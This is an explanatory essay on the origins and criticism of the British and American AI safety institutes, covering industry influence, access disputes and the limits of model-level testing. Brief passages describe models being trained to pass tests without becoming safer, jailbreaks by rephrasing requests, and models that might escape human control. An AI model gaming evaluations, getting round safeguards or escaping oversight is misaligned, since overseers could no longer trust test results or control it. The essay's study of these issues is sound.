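The American institute began closer to NIST's usual work on standards. The White House said the institute would put NIST's existing risk framework into practice by writing guidelines and creating tools and benchmarks. *NIST Introduces the Leaders of the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, a summary by the law firm Husch Blackwell, also lists evaluating models among its duties. Neither its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, nor its chief technology officer, Elham Tabassi of NIST, came from an AI developer.

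The day after their appointment, in February 2024, the Commerce Department launched a consortium to support the institute, which NIST said had more than 200 members. Any organisation with an interest in AI safety could take part, according to Government Technology's *National AI Safety Institute Consortium Takes Shape*. Carnegie Mellon University and civil society groups joined, but so did nearly every large American technology company. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, said that the institute could not work "in a bubble separate from industry", as PYMNTS's *Over 200 US AI Firms Join Government's Consortium on Safety* reported. The consortium gave companies a formal place in the American institute's work. NIST first called for members in November 2023, after the administration had decided to create the institute, so the consortium cannot explain that decision, but it could well have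 affected what the institute studied afterwards.

### Whether industry asked for testing

AI companies may have asked governments to test models, or they may have gone along with an idea that officials already had. Companies and officials may also have both got the idea from the same small group of experts.

Anthropic made the clearest request, in Clark's Senate testimony of 2022 and the company's proposal of April 2023. Just over six months after the proposal, the administration put its institute in NIST and made cooperation with it voluntary. This was very similar to what Anthropic had asked for, which is the kind of evidence that critics need.

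This evidence does not show that Anthropic's request caused the decision. NIST had tested facial recognition systems for years and was the obvious home for any American programme to measure AI. The administration tied the institute to a framework that NIST had published in January 2023, before Anthropic made its proposal. An official who had never read the proposal might easily have chosen the same arrangement.

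Industry's acceptance is much better documented. In the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic welcomed the British institute. Hogarth later added praise from Altman, from Microsoft's president Brad Smith, and from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. Amodei wanted governments to be able to measure risks he took seriously, while LeCun hoped hard data would replace "wild speculations", so he presumably expected the tests to calm people down. Company leaders who disagreed about the danger could all support measuring it, particularly when the results were not binding.

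In October 2024 the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, led a joint letter urging Congress to give the American institute a permanent basis in law. Large developers signed it, as did universities and non-profits. Like other support from developers after the founding, the letter is weak evidence that they had wanted the institute in the first place. It is also hard to read as a purely commercial request, because universities and non-profits signed it too.

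Officials presented testing as the government's own initiative. Sunak said that companies should not mark their own homework, "as many of them agree", which presents the idea as his and the companies as agreeing with it. A year later, UK AI Safety Institute staff wrote in *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* that there had been "no playbook" for such a body. These accounts deserve some suspicion, since no prime minister would announce that he had taken his policy from the firms it covered. The remark about the playbook is also truer of the organisation than of its tests, for which a detailed plan had been published.

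In the Frontier AI Taskforce's second report, Hogarth wrote that he had met AI researchers in San Francisco's Bay Area who supported the Taskforce "behind the scenes". Some had been urging colleagues to join it, and others had been "spending their goodwill with company leaders" to promote its work. If company leaders had asked for government testing, researchers would hardly have needed to use up goodwill persuading them that it mattered. This suggests that much of the pressure for testing came from researchers, some of them probably inside the companies, who knew one another and the people Hogarth was hiring.

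The same small group appears in the documents. In July, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* for regulating the most capable models. Their affiliations included OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, think tanks and universities. Three of the six lead authors (Anderljung, Leung and Whittlestone) had also worked on the May evaluation paper. Leung went to the British institute. Christiano, who also co-wrote the May paper, became head of AI safety at the American institute after his time as a British adviser. Bengio, another co-author, led the international scientific report that the summit commissioned.

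Self-replication is a useful example to trace because few civil servants would have thought to test for it unprompted. ARC Evals tested GPT-4 and Claude for it. In May, Shevlane and colleagues listed it as a dangerous capability, and in July the White House commitments included it. By November, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had made autonomous replication one of the British institute's priorities. A non-profit ran the earliest of these tests, although Christiano had previously led a research team at OpenAI.

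The movement of staff from companies to the institutes fits this explanation better than it fits the idea that industry deliberately placed its own people there. Leung joined the Taskforce about four months after the June 2023 decision to turn to testing, and Geoffrey Irving came from Google DeepMind only in early 2024. They could not have caused that decision, but they had plenty of opportunity to shape the tests.

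A shared group of experts is therefore the most likely source of the method, with Anthropic's request as a possible contributing cause in the United States. This is only a partial defence of the institutes, because most of the May paper's authors worked for developers, and they chose to study extreme risks and set aside structural ones. A government that recruits from such a group can adopt its priorities without any company lobbying for them, and that would still be agenda capture. But Bengio, Christiano and the Center for AI Safety worried about extreme risks from outside the companies, so the choice of subject was not purely commercial.

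The British institute's plans for work on societal impacts did include subjects that the group had left out, and Chowdhury's appointment gave that work an experienced leader from outside the frontier developers. But by February 2024, Hogarth reported, she and the institute had agreed to find other ways of working together. Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist who had worked with DeepMind since its early days, took charge of societal impacts.

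The most useful missing evidence on Britain is the government's correspondence with the companies between 24 April and 18 June 2023. It would show who first raised access to models, and whether ministers had already decided to test them when the companies agreed to share them.

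## November 2023 to May 2024: objections to the summit's priorities, and the dispute over access

On 30 October 2023, four days after Rishi Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute, more than 100 organisations and individuals told him in an open letter that his summit at Bletchley Park was "a missed opportunity". They objected to the guest list and the agenda, and did not mention government testing of AI models. Other critics addressed testing within days, and by February 2024 some of the companies that had agreed to it reportedly had complaints too.

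### The open letter and the communique

Three British groups organised the letter: the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the national federation of unions; Connected by Data, which campaigns for the public to have a say over data and AI; and Open Rights Group, which defends privacy and free expression online. The signatories included the American union federation AFL-CIO, the European and international union confederations, Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy International, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute (Cantwell-Corn, 2023, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*).

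In the full text, which the TUC published, the signatories called the summit a "closed door event". They said it focused on the remote risks of systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". They contrasted those risks with harms people already suffered, such as losing a job because of an algorithm or being judged by a lender on their postcode. They added that a handful of technology companies were squeezing out small businesses and artists. They asked for the people most exposed to these harms to have an equal seat at the summit and in the work that followed.

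In a comment on the letter, Abby Burke of Open Rights Group went further and accused the government of letting businesses that profit from AI "set the UK's agenda". Neither she nor the signatories offered evidence that companies had chosen the summit's subjects. They were right that the subjects suited the companies, but many researchers with no stake in those companies also worried about extreme risks.

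A smaller group dealt with testing directly. On 1 November, 12 signatories issued the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023). Seven were organisations:

- the Ada Lovelace Institute
- the AI Now Institute
- the Algorithmic Justice League
- the Center for Democracy and Technology
- the Centre for Long-Term Resilience
- RealML
- Responsible AI UK

The other five were researchers who signed as individuals: Alondra Nelson, Camille Francois, Chinasa Okolo, Deborah Raji and Marietje Schaake.

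They wanted governments to enforce existing law first, then pass new laws that would require independent testing at every stage of development and use, make someone legally liable when things went wrong, and let regulators impose penalties. They also said that any institute that came out of the summit should study AI where people use it, and ask whether AI is the right tool for the job at all. It should be clearly independent of industry, with regulators and researchers setting the terms for evaluators' access. They added that governments should not use the need for more research as a reason to delay protections they already knew how to provide.

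These critics wanted more testing than the government was offering, and they wanted it to have legal force. AI Now could sign despite its case against audits because it had always accepted technical examination with legal consequences. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience is a more surprising name on the list. Jess Whittlestone worked there when she co-wrote the May 2023 paper on dangerous-capability evaluations, so at least one signatory had close ties to the people who developed the institutes' method.

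The signatories also wrote that companies could not be allowed to "mark their own homework", the phrase that Sunak and Ian Hogarth used to justify the institute. Sunak was still using it in 2026, when he told The Star, in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), that marking was "the job of democratic institutions". Both sides therefore agreed that developers should not judge their own products, but they disagreed about whether a government body counts as independent when it can test a new model only if the developer hands it over.

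### Amba Kak at the summit

Amba Kak, AI Now's executive director, was one of three civil society representatives at the summit table. On 2 November she addressed government leaders and company executives. Her speech, published as *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak* (Kak, 2023), began with the companies' commitments on testing before release, which Sunak had just announced. She welcomed the "global momentum towards independent testing", but called the consensus "fragile" until lawmakers put it into national regulation.

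She then asked why a developer would change a product against its own commercial interest, and whether evaluators had the money, access and legal protection to do the job. She wanted "real enforceable consequences" for any harm the evaluators found, and no wide release until a company had shown it had dealt with the risks and complied with existing law. She also asked what would happen to AI systems already on sale, which the commitments for the next generation of models did not cover.

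The rest of her speech was about market structure. She said that people at the summit treated ever larger models as inevitable. Larger models need more chips, cloud computing and data. She said that Nvidia had a near monopoly in chips and that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled the cloud. She warned that the result would be "further entrenching the dominance of a handful of private actors".

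She did not say that testing would entrench the companies, though the AI Now Institute later put her praise for the testing commitments and this warning into a single sentence, which can give that impression. She blamed the concentration on a business model built on surveillance and on regulators who had acted too late. A critic could still connect testing to concentration, because a programme for testing the next generation of models is based on the assumption that a few companies will build them. But that is an argument about what the summit left out, and it would apply equally if the tests were mandatory.

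Kak also gave examples of governments working on competition outside the summit. President Biden's new executive order encouraged the Federal Trade Commission to consider rules on competition in AI, and Britain's Competition and Markets Authority had published a report on competition in foundation models. Both governments were looking at market structure in the same months that they were founding their institutes, which weakens the claim that testing displaced this work, at least in 2023. However, publishing a report or encouraging an agency to consider rules does not change who controls the chips.

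### The House of Lords inquiry

The Communications and Digital Committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British Parliament, opened an inquiry into large language models in July 2023 and heard 41 expert witnesses. In its report, *Large language models and generative AI*, published on 2 February 2024, the committee supported the government's general approach and praised the summit, but concluded that the government had "pivoted too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety".

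They supported this with a timeline showing that in 2023 the Taskforce turned from AI adoption to safety and the government disbanded two advisory bodies. In July it disbanded the AI Council, which had advised it on spreading the technology, and in September the advisory board of its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, told the committee that the government had gone into "the tunnel of safety and security risks". The Open Data Institute, a non-profit, said large technology companies had done much to shape the narrow view of risk on the summit's agenda.

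Ministers and officials disagreed. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, said that the government had disbanded the two groups to be more agile. According to a UK Parliament transcript, he also told the committee that there might be a "false dichotomy" between safety and innovation, since people would not adopt untrustworthy AI. Hogarth argued that the national security problems were urgent and had to come before the opportunities.

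The committee's criticism overlaps only partly with that of the civil society groups. Its members wanted more attention to discrimination, bias and data protection, but they also wanted computing power, skills, help for university spin-off companies and possibly a British large language model. They thought fears of human extinction were exaggerated. People who agreed that the government's view of safety was too narrow could still want to spend the money very differently.

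According to the report, the government told the committee that the institute would receive about £400 million by the end of the decade, including £100 million over its first two financial years. In April, ministers had promised £100 million to a Taskforce whose main job was adoption. If it was the same money, testing crowded out support for British AI businesses, not research on AI in use. The institute's budget for 2023–24 alone was nearly 90 times the £400,000 given to the government's Fairness Innovation Challenge, the scheme on bias that Peter Kyle later cited. The government also funded university research and fellowships on AI, so this comparison does not cover everything it spent on the two subjects.

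The committee reached the same conclusion as Kak on testing. It called reliance on voluntary commitments from a few firms "naïve" and recommended mandatory safety tests for high-risk, high-impact models. It also asked for a legal review of liability, evidently seeing no need for Parliament to choose between the two.

The committee described how capture might happen. Companies might lobby, officials without technical knowledge might come to depend on a narrow pool of private experts, or groupthink could lead to capture without anyone intending it. The rules might then favour established companies by keeping new ones out. The committee recommended that the government make competition an explicit aim of AI policy, measure how new policies and standards affect it, have people challenge policy from an opponent's point of view, and publish proposed technical standards for comment.

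Some of the witnesses who warned of capture had interests of their own. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, said that speculative claims about risk might create a "government-protected cartel". Ben Brooks of Stability AI, which releases models for others to build on, asked for competition to become a policy objective. Companies like Stability AI feared that safety rules would favour rivals such as OpenAI and Google, which keep their models closed. An approach said to suit "industry" may therefore suit only some of its companies.

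The committee also considered conflicts of interest among outside experts, using the case of Hogarth, who had invested widely in AI businesses. It found "no suggestion of a link" between his investments, his appointment and the later changes in policy. It still asked the government to publish more about how it handled such conflicts, and to confirm within six months of an appointment that it had done so. The charge that personal interest lay behind Britain's turn to safety is one of the few claims about the origins of that turn that an outside body has examined.

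### The government's answer

The department rejected the findings in a statement on the day the report came out. When Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, appeared before the committee the following week, its chair, Baroness Stowell, asked her why. Donelan replied that there was "a lot of commonality" between the report and the government's plans, according to the UK Parliament transcript. The formal response came on 2 May. Stowell wrote back that ministers had done too little to uphold competition in AI or to protect key public bodies against capture, Computer Weekly reported.

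Donelan (2024) replied to her in a letter on 16 May. On competition, she pointed to a bill then before Parliament that would give the Competition and Markets Authority new powers over firms with entrenched market power in digital markets, including AI. On capture, she said the government had brought experts in "without compromising our impartiality", and that the institute "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation".

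Donelan's point about competition is good, because the bill would give a regulator real powers over market structure, which AI Now had been asking governments to use. Her point about capture is weaker, because it does not address the committee's worry about groupthink. She wrote in the same paragraph that the institute would provide "foundational insights" for the government's approach to regulation. If so, the institute's choice of subjects matters even though it regulates nobody. Her letter did not take up the committee's proposals for outside challenge and published drafts.

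### The dispute over access

The voluntary arrangement was under strain by then. In February 2024 the Financial Times, citing anonymous sources, reported that leading AI companies were pressing the British institute to speed up its tests. Gale (2024) relayed the report in *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'*. The companies wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if the institute found a fault. Digital Watch's *Major tech companies urging UK to expedite AI safety tests* named Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

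The Bletchley statement had left both questions open, and a company deciding when to launch a product would reasonably want to know whether a government test could delay the launch.

How much access the companies gave is harder to establish. The Ada Lovelace Institute listed Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic as having committed to let the AI Security Institute test their latest models before release. The AI Security Institute published its first technical results in May 2024, in its *Fourth progress report*. They came from tests in April on models that were already public. Testers can use such models without special access from the developer, so the results do not show whether any company had kept its promise. The institute could also have tested unreleased models and kept the findings confidential.

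Critics can use this episode to show how much the institute depended on the companies. Its staff could not set a deadline for receiving a model or insist on a particular kind of access, and the companies could question the terms after agreeing to take part. In the same week that Donelan wrote to Stowell, the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that the AI Safety Institute could get models only with the companies' agreement, as Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reported.

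Evaluators outside government also depended on developers for access. Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, said in *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* (Henshall, 2024) that evaluators like METR, formerly ARC Evals, risk losing access if they criticise a company. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, said that governments should require developers to give evaluators access. Her colleague Chris Painter described METR's work with companies as closer to research collaboration than to outside oversight. The British institute was in a somewhat stronger position because a government can threaten to legislate, though the government was in no hurry to pass a law.

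Defenders can cite the same episode against the claim that testing was the companies' idea. If the companies had designed an easy procedure for themselves, they would hardly have needed to ask a government how it planned to use the results. If the report was right, four of the most important developers found the tests slow and their purpose unclear. Digital Watch did not name Anthropic, which had asked for government testing more plainly than any other developer. That fits the view that the developers disagreed with one another, but it cannot prove it, because the list comes from a second-hand account of anonymous sources.

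This defence is limited, because a company can ask for faster tests without refusing them, and can like the idea of government testing while disliking a particular government's version of it. Developers might welcome a quick, private check that cannot block a release, but object once it threatens to delay one. In that case the voluntary terms suited them, whatever they thought of the tests. Kak, the Lords committee and Barnes all accepted the need for tests but objected to the voluntary terms, so the dispute supports their criticism better than it supports a case against testing itself.

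Some people who worried about extreme risks also objected to the emphasis on testing. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which had strongly approved of the White House's testing commitments in July 2023. By March 2024 he was telling Henshall that voluntary testing could not be relied on and that the focus on it had distracted from "real governance things", such as laws to make AI companies liable for damage. Hendrycks also advised xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. He shared the institutes' concerns, so his complaint shows that critics can make the displacement claim without thinking extreme risks are far-fetched. Barnes partly agreed with him. She said that evaluations should not be the only work on AI safety, but that a flawed testing plan that people could improve was better than none.

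Access did improve, and *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (Hersey, 2024) reported that the institute had tested 16 models by November 2024. Officials said that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had come forward because the institute was "world leading", though they expected promised legislation to make it easier to work with more companies. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the institute its Mythos model, which it had withheld from the public because it was so good at finding security flaws. The Star reported that no other government body outside the United States received the model for safety testing. The institute published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely. Anthropic had shared the model voluntarily, and the institute lost access to new models for a time that autumn.

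## 2024: the Ada Lovelace Institute's case that testing models is not enough

On 17 May 2024, the day after Michelle Donelan defended the British institute in her letter to Baroness Stowell, the Ada Lovelace Institute published *Safety first?*, an article by Davies, Strait and Birtwistle. They agreed that tests help people explore what a model can do, but argued that tests cannot establish whether a model, or a product built on it, is safe for its users.

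The Ada Lovelace Institute published the research behind the article in July as *Under the radar?* (2024), a paper of more than 100 pages by Jones, Hardalupas and Agnew.

### The interviews

Jones, Hardalupas and Agnew reviewed the literature on evaluation between mid-December 2023 and early February 2024, and interviewed 16 experts. Four worked for companies that develop foundation models, four for independent organisations that evaluate them, six were academics, one was a consultant and one came from a government body. The interviewers asked what evaluation means, how people carry it out, where it falls short and what should follow from the results.

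The Arts and Humanities Research Council funded the study, and the Department for Culture, Media and Sport supported it through UK Research and Innovation, the national research funding body. According to the project's web page, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Evaluation of foundation models*, UK Research and Innovation supplied the initial hypotheses, but the findings do not represent the department's views. Officials from the technology department, which runs the AI Safety Institute, commented on drafts. One part of the government was therefore paying for a study of the method's weaknesses while another spent far more on using it. Unlike some witnesses who had warned the Lords committee about capture, the researchers had no product of their own to protect.

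Sixteen interviews can show what kinds of problems specialists see, but not how common those problems are. Jones, Hardalupas and Agnew cite interviewees by number, so readers can check how many people support each claim. The interviews ran from January to April 2024 according to the summary, and from December 2023 to February 2024 according to the methodology. Either way, they ended before the AI Safety Institute published its first technical results in May, so the interviewees were mostly judging tests by companies and academics. An independent evaluator who did discuss the institute saw promise in its early work.

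### Passing a test without being safer

Training a model on the test questions is like showing a student the exam paper in advance, and a developer can do it by accident. Models learn from vast amounts of text, which may include published tests, and some also learn from conversations in which users paste in the questions. A developer can also publish only its model's best results, or hire the evaluator it expects to be most lenient.

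Two interviewees worried that once a measure is public, companies will build models to satisfy it without reducing the underlying risk. Jones, Hardalupas and Agnew cited Volkswagen, which admitted in 2015 that 11 million of its vehicles carried software for cheating emissions tests.

Evaluators can protect a test by keeping it secret. Yarin Gal, the British institute's research director, advised evaluators to assume that the setting is always "adversarial", and the institute kept details of its methods confidential. The public cannot check a secret test, but secrecy makes the objection about gaming much weaker against a government body with private questions than against the public benchmarks that companies run on their own models.

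### The tested version and the version on sale

The public rarely uses a bare model. The developer adds filters that block some questions and answers, and may connect the model to a search engine, a calculator or other tools. Other companies may then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own specialised data. Fine-tuning can override the model's safety features even when nobody intends it to.

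Davies, Strait and Birtwistle wrote that government testers generally got access through an API, a connection that lets software send prompts to a model and receive its answers, and could not examine the training data. They feared a "bait-and-switch", in which an institute tests one version and billions of people use another. This can happen without dishonesty, because software companies keep improving their products after testing. Two interviewees said that results were sometimes redundant by the time evaluators had finished.

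The mismatch can also make a model look worse than the product, because a test of the unfiltered model may find dangerous answers that the filters would have stopped. A regulator can't learn much about the product from either result until someone tests the filters as well.

### Safety as a matter of use

Davies, Strait and Birtwistle thought the most fundamental problem was that safety is not an inherent property, so nobody can evaluate it "in a vacuum". When regulators assess a drug or an aircraft engine, they have a fairly good idea how people will use it. They can also weigh its risks against its benefits, and refuse a cancer drug that does not work well enough to justify its side effects. Nobody can make that judgement about GPT-4 in general, because it has no single intended use. Two interviewees, one of them at an AI developer, thought testing without a use in mind was meaningless.

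A model can do well on one of the tests in *Under the radar?* and still be biased. The evaluator tells the model that a board meeting started late because a man and a woman were late, asks which of them was the secretary, and compares the probabilities of the two answers. A lopsided result indicates bias, but an even result doesn't rule it out. Other researchers have found racial bias in how language models respond to dialect, which tests for explicit racism may miss.

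Research on use is different because it studies the user as much as the model. In one proposal, a recruiter chooses a candidate with a model's help while researchers record the exchange. They count the recruiter's follow-up questions and measure how much a wrong score from the model influenced the decision. Jones, Hardalupas and Agnew found very few direct evaluations of this kind of overreliance.

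Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor had gone further in March 2024 in *AI safety is not a model property*. They argued that the question of whether AI is safe has no meaning until someone specifies a context. They compared making a model that nobody can misuse to making "a computer that can't be used for bad things", a line that the Berkman Klein Center (2024) at Harvard University picked out. People in AI, they wrote, so take for granted that safety is a property of the model that they hardly ever state it. Because of this assumption, companies invest in red teaming before release, researchers try to repair models' safety training, and policymakers look for the amount of computing power above which a model becomes dangerous.

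Their argument about misuse depends on the information the model has. Suppose a fraudster asks a model for a short email that reminds a colleague of a deadline and links to a document. The email is harmless, but the linked page, which the fraudster never gives the model, contains the fraud. The model could not refuse this request without refusing thousands of honest ones. An email filter that checks the link has a better chance of stopping the fraud.

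Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that work on the model alone was unlikely to make AI safe. Davies, Strait and Birtwistle took a milder view, and thought that developers could do important safety work on models and that laboratory tests had value. Both arguments are reasons to distrust anyone who infers from a good test result that a product is safe, but neither is a reason to stop testing models.

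### Whose interests the tests serve

Davies, Strait and Birtwistle also reported that many of the evaluators they spoke to thought current practices suited companies' interests better than those of the public or regulators. This part of their case bears most directly on agenda capture and has the weakest published support.

The sentence in *Under the radar?* that comes closest to this criticism is based on one interviewee, from an independent evaluation organisation, who saw little incentive to develop good tests. Elsewhere in the paper, four interviewees expressed a milder concern that tests from industry and academia did not match what regulators and the public needed. One of the four worked for an AI developer. The article may have had wider support, because its writers mentioned conversations with "dozens" of specialists, but they did not say how many held this view.

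The paper is more convincing about how companies' preferences spread. OpenAI reported GPT-3's results on two public benchmarks, HellaSwag and MMLU, and other developers adopted them because this made comparison easy. The benchmarks became standard without anyone showing that they measured what mattered most. An academic or government official who uses a common benchmark may therefore be using one that academics wrote but a company made popular.

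Interviewees also doubted that companies act on bad results. One, who worked at an AI developer, said some companies had a culture of wilful ignorance and avoided tests so that nobody could hold them responsible for flaws found later. But others noted that OpenAI had delayed GPT-4 to test it and add safeguards.

### What a clean result can prove

Suppose testers put 1,000 parents' questions to the model behind the medical-advice app described earlier, and it never gives a dangerous answer. Let *p* be the share of all such questions that the model would answer dangerously. If the questions are independent, the chance of seeing no dangerous answers in the test is (1 − *p*)^1000.

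If a model gives no dangerous answers in 1,000 tests, the testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate, *p*, is below about 0.3%. At that rate, (1 − *p*)^1000 is about 0.05, so a clean run would still happen 5% of the time. The testers can't rule out lower rates, so the model may never fail, or it may give up to about 3,000 dangerous answers in a million uses. To lower the limit to one failure in a million, they would need about three million clean results in a row.

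Drug researchers have a shortcut for this calculation, the rule of three. If none of *n* patients has a particular side effect, the upper limit on its frequency is 3/*n*. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the rule as a regulatory requirement and notes that it applies to subgroups too. If only 50 of the 1,000 questions came from parents writing in a second language, the limit for them is 3/50, or 6%, compared with 0.3% for all the questions together.

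*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. The testing of the medical model falls short on these questions. Graders who are not doctors may miss a dangerous reply. A test that ends with the reply cannot show whether a parent read it, felt reassured and waited another night before seeking care.

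Even the 0.3% limit holds only if the questions are a random sample of what users will ask. Suppose the testers wrote tidy questions with every relevant symptom, but one real use in ten is a long, muddled exchange in which the parent leaves a symptom out. The test then sets no limit on failures in those exchanges. If the app fails in 5% of them and never fails elsewhere, it still gives dangerous advice 5,000 times in a million uses, more than the 3,000 the testers took to be the maximum.

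The limit also stops applying when the product changes. If the company rewrites the app's instructions or connects a search tool, the 1,000 results come from a version that no longer exists. They may still be a good guide, because many changes are small, but the calculation doesn't show how good.

Attackers are an even harder case, because they do not ask random questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research in which people got around a model's safety training by rephrasing a harmful request, for example in the past tense. Once someone finds a trick like this, others can copy it, so a failure that was very rare among ordinary questions can become common among people trying to cause it.

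Drug trials have the same statistical limits, but regulators can still approve drugs because every tablet is the same, the approval covers a stated use, and doctors and companies report side effects afterwards. Jones, Hardalupas and Agnew contrasted paracetamol, whose uses and risks are well known, with AI systems, which may differ in each deployment. The contrast slightly overstates how well medicine is tested, since doctors also prescribe drugs for untested uses. But a doctor who does this usually knows it, while an app's users have no way to tell that their question was unlike the ones in the test.

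### Powers to compel access and block release

Davies, Strait and Birtwistle also compared who holds power in AI testing and in drug regulation. Drug companies help to decide what a trial should measure, but regulators set the standards and have the final say on whether a drug goes on sale. The article likened voluntary AI testing to a system in which the drug company alone sets the standards and regulators cannot refuse the drug. The comparison is only partly fair to the British institute, which designed its own tests. But the institute could not block a model's release, and in 2024 it was still struggling to get models before they were released.

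The article proposed laws that would give the institute and other regulators two main powers:

- They could compel companies to hand over models, training data and documentation, including estimates of energy and water use and information about labour practices. A company that refused could not operate in Britain, a market of nearly 70 million people.
- They could block the release of models or products that appeared too unsafe, and remove unsafe products from sale. The article's example was software that clones voices, which fraudsters already used widely.

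The institute would also work with sector regulators on tests for particular uses of AI. Andrew Strait's colleagues suggested starting with the government's own pilots, such as AI Red Box, and studying how they affected the staff who used them. The cost would be high. Established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year, well above the British institute's present funding, and the article suggested that AI companies might have to pay fees, as drug and finance companies do.

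*Under the radar?* presents testing as one of several layers of protection. The researchers borrowed the "Swiss cheese" model from safety engineering, in which every safeguard has holes and an accident happens only when the holes line up. Their layers were binding codes of practice, tests of data, models and specific uses, legal audits, compulsory reporting of incidents, and monitoring after release. They also said clear liability rules should accompany testing. AI Now had argued a year earlier that audits tend to displace such remedies, but the Ada Lovelace Institute treated tests and remedies as compatible if the government provided both.

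If tests cannot show that a model is safe, it seems odd for these proposals to let a regulator block a model because of a test. Jones, Hardalupas and Agnew were aware of this difficulty. They ranked three possible uses of evaluations by how workable they were at the time, and put licensing last, behind exploring new risks and investigating a specific suspicion. A false alarm could keep an acceptable product off the market, and a company that knew the test in advance would train its model to pass.

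Thirteen of the 16 interviewees agreed that an evaluation can show a model to be unsafe but cannot prove it safe. A regulator could therefore refuse a model that fails without treating a pass as approval. This would be a much weaker check than the one on medicines, because a drug company has to supply positive evidence for a particular use. One independent evaluator suggested following aviation, where authorities certify a type of aircraft instead of defining safety for all aircraft. For AI, that would mean approving a medical app or a recruitment tool, which is more a job for health and employment regulators than for a body that tests frontier models.

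Regulators can also act without approving anything in advance. In December 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years and made it delete its models and related data, after finding that its system was racially biased. The commission acted under existing law, after the system had been used on customers. Acting at that stage is too late for a model that could help someone start an epidemic, though it may be soon enough for a product that misidentifies shoppers.

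### The institute's disclaimer

The most common defence of the British institute is that it never claimed to certify safety. Its founding document ruled that out, and the critics knew it. Jones, Hardalupas and Agnew opened their introduction with the institute's statement that its evaluations were "not comprehensive assessments of an AI system's safety". Kore and Dhawan later set the same statement beside the objections in *Safety first?*.

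The disclaimer rebuts the charge that the institute misled the public, but not the complaint that nobody else was doing the job. Declining to vouch for the model does not make a parent who uses the medical app any safer. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had itself written that governments needed "technical and sociotechnical expertise", meaning knowledge both of the technology and of how technology and people affect each other. By that standard, a programme made up mainly of tests on models was incomplete.

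The AI Safety Institute also had a practical reason to begin with models. When the AI Safety Institute (2024) described its approach to evaluations in February, it had two dozen researchers. They could test a handful of models, but not the thousands of products that companies were building on them. When a developer fixes a flaw in a model, the flaw also disappears from many of those products at once. This is a good argument for starting with models when the staff is small, but it doesn't apply to the other regulators, which already had staff who understood medicine, finance or employment.

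Critics also worry that people will treat a test as a clearance even when it comes with a disclaimer. There is some evidence of this. Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, written in support of a new British regulator, rebuts the argument that the country does not need one because the institute already provides protection. Ritchie did not name anyone who had made the argument, so it is unclear how common it is.

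### Hazards that lie in the model

In May 2024, Cullen O'Keefe replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. He agreed with much of their essay but objected to blanket statements. He wrote that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it or the setting where people use it, and that deciding between them takes skill.

Ritchie made a more specific case for working on the model, citing models that help people hack a bank or make a biological weapon, models that might escape human control, and models that start sexual conversations with children. Ritchie argued that only developers can deal with such hazards, because the companies that build apps have neither the expertise nor the means. A government that wants models to resist attempts to get round their safeguards can ask a few developers once or ask thousands of app makers separately.

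The example of children is weaker than the others, because an app maker can check users' ages and limit conversations to homework.

Tests for help with hacking also avoid much of the statistical problem, because testers mainly need to know whether the model can do it at all, rather than how often it is wrong, as they would with medical advice. If a model breaks into a well-defended network once in 100 attempts, that is alarming, because an attacker can try 100 times. If it never succeeds, that is still weak evidence of safety, since a more skilled attacker or better tools may get more out of the same model. Gal has made the similar point that the flaws testers do find give only a lower limit on the risk.

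This reply is therefore a good defence of the AI Safety Institute's decision to test models for dangerous capabilities. It does not address biased recruitment tools or bad medical advice, which were the Ada Lovelace Institute's main concern. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also still applies to cyberattacks, because a bank's security staff may want the same attack code as a thief. A test can show that a model writes such code, but someone then has to decide who may use the model, which is a decision about deployment.

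Anthropic faced this decision with Mythos, and gave chosen businesses early access so that they could prepare their defences. Ritchie complained that American executives had made the choice after talking to companies such as Microsoft and Apple. The British government's institute had tested the model, but the government had no formal influence over who got it. Davies, Strait and Birtwistle had called for a public authority with power to act on test results. In this case the testing method worked well, but there was no such authority.

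A British power to block models would not stop people elsewhere from using a blocked model to attack British banks or create a virus that crosses borders. Ritchie conceded that this objection has some merit for the most severe international risks, but pointed out that a ban would work against other risks, such as a product that harms children who use it.

### The same problems in 2026

Two years later, many researchers accept the main objections to model-level testing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests before release and how they perform in real use. It describes error-prone models that scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable ones, and concludes that understanding a system's risk requires examining real deployments. The critics' argument about method now appears in a report that AISI, the British institute,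 coordinates.

Model updates remain a problem for testing. *Safety first?* compared AI models with drugs and engines, but *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) makes a closer comparison, with aircraft software, which manufacturers freeze after certification. AI developers, by contrast, keep retraining their models and giving them new tools, and a company that has built a product on a model may have no control over these updates.

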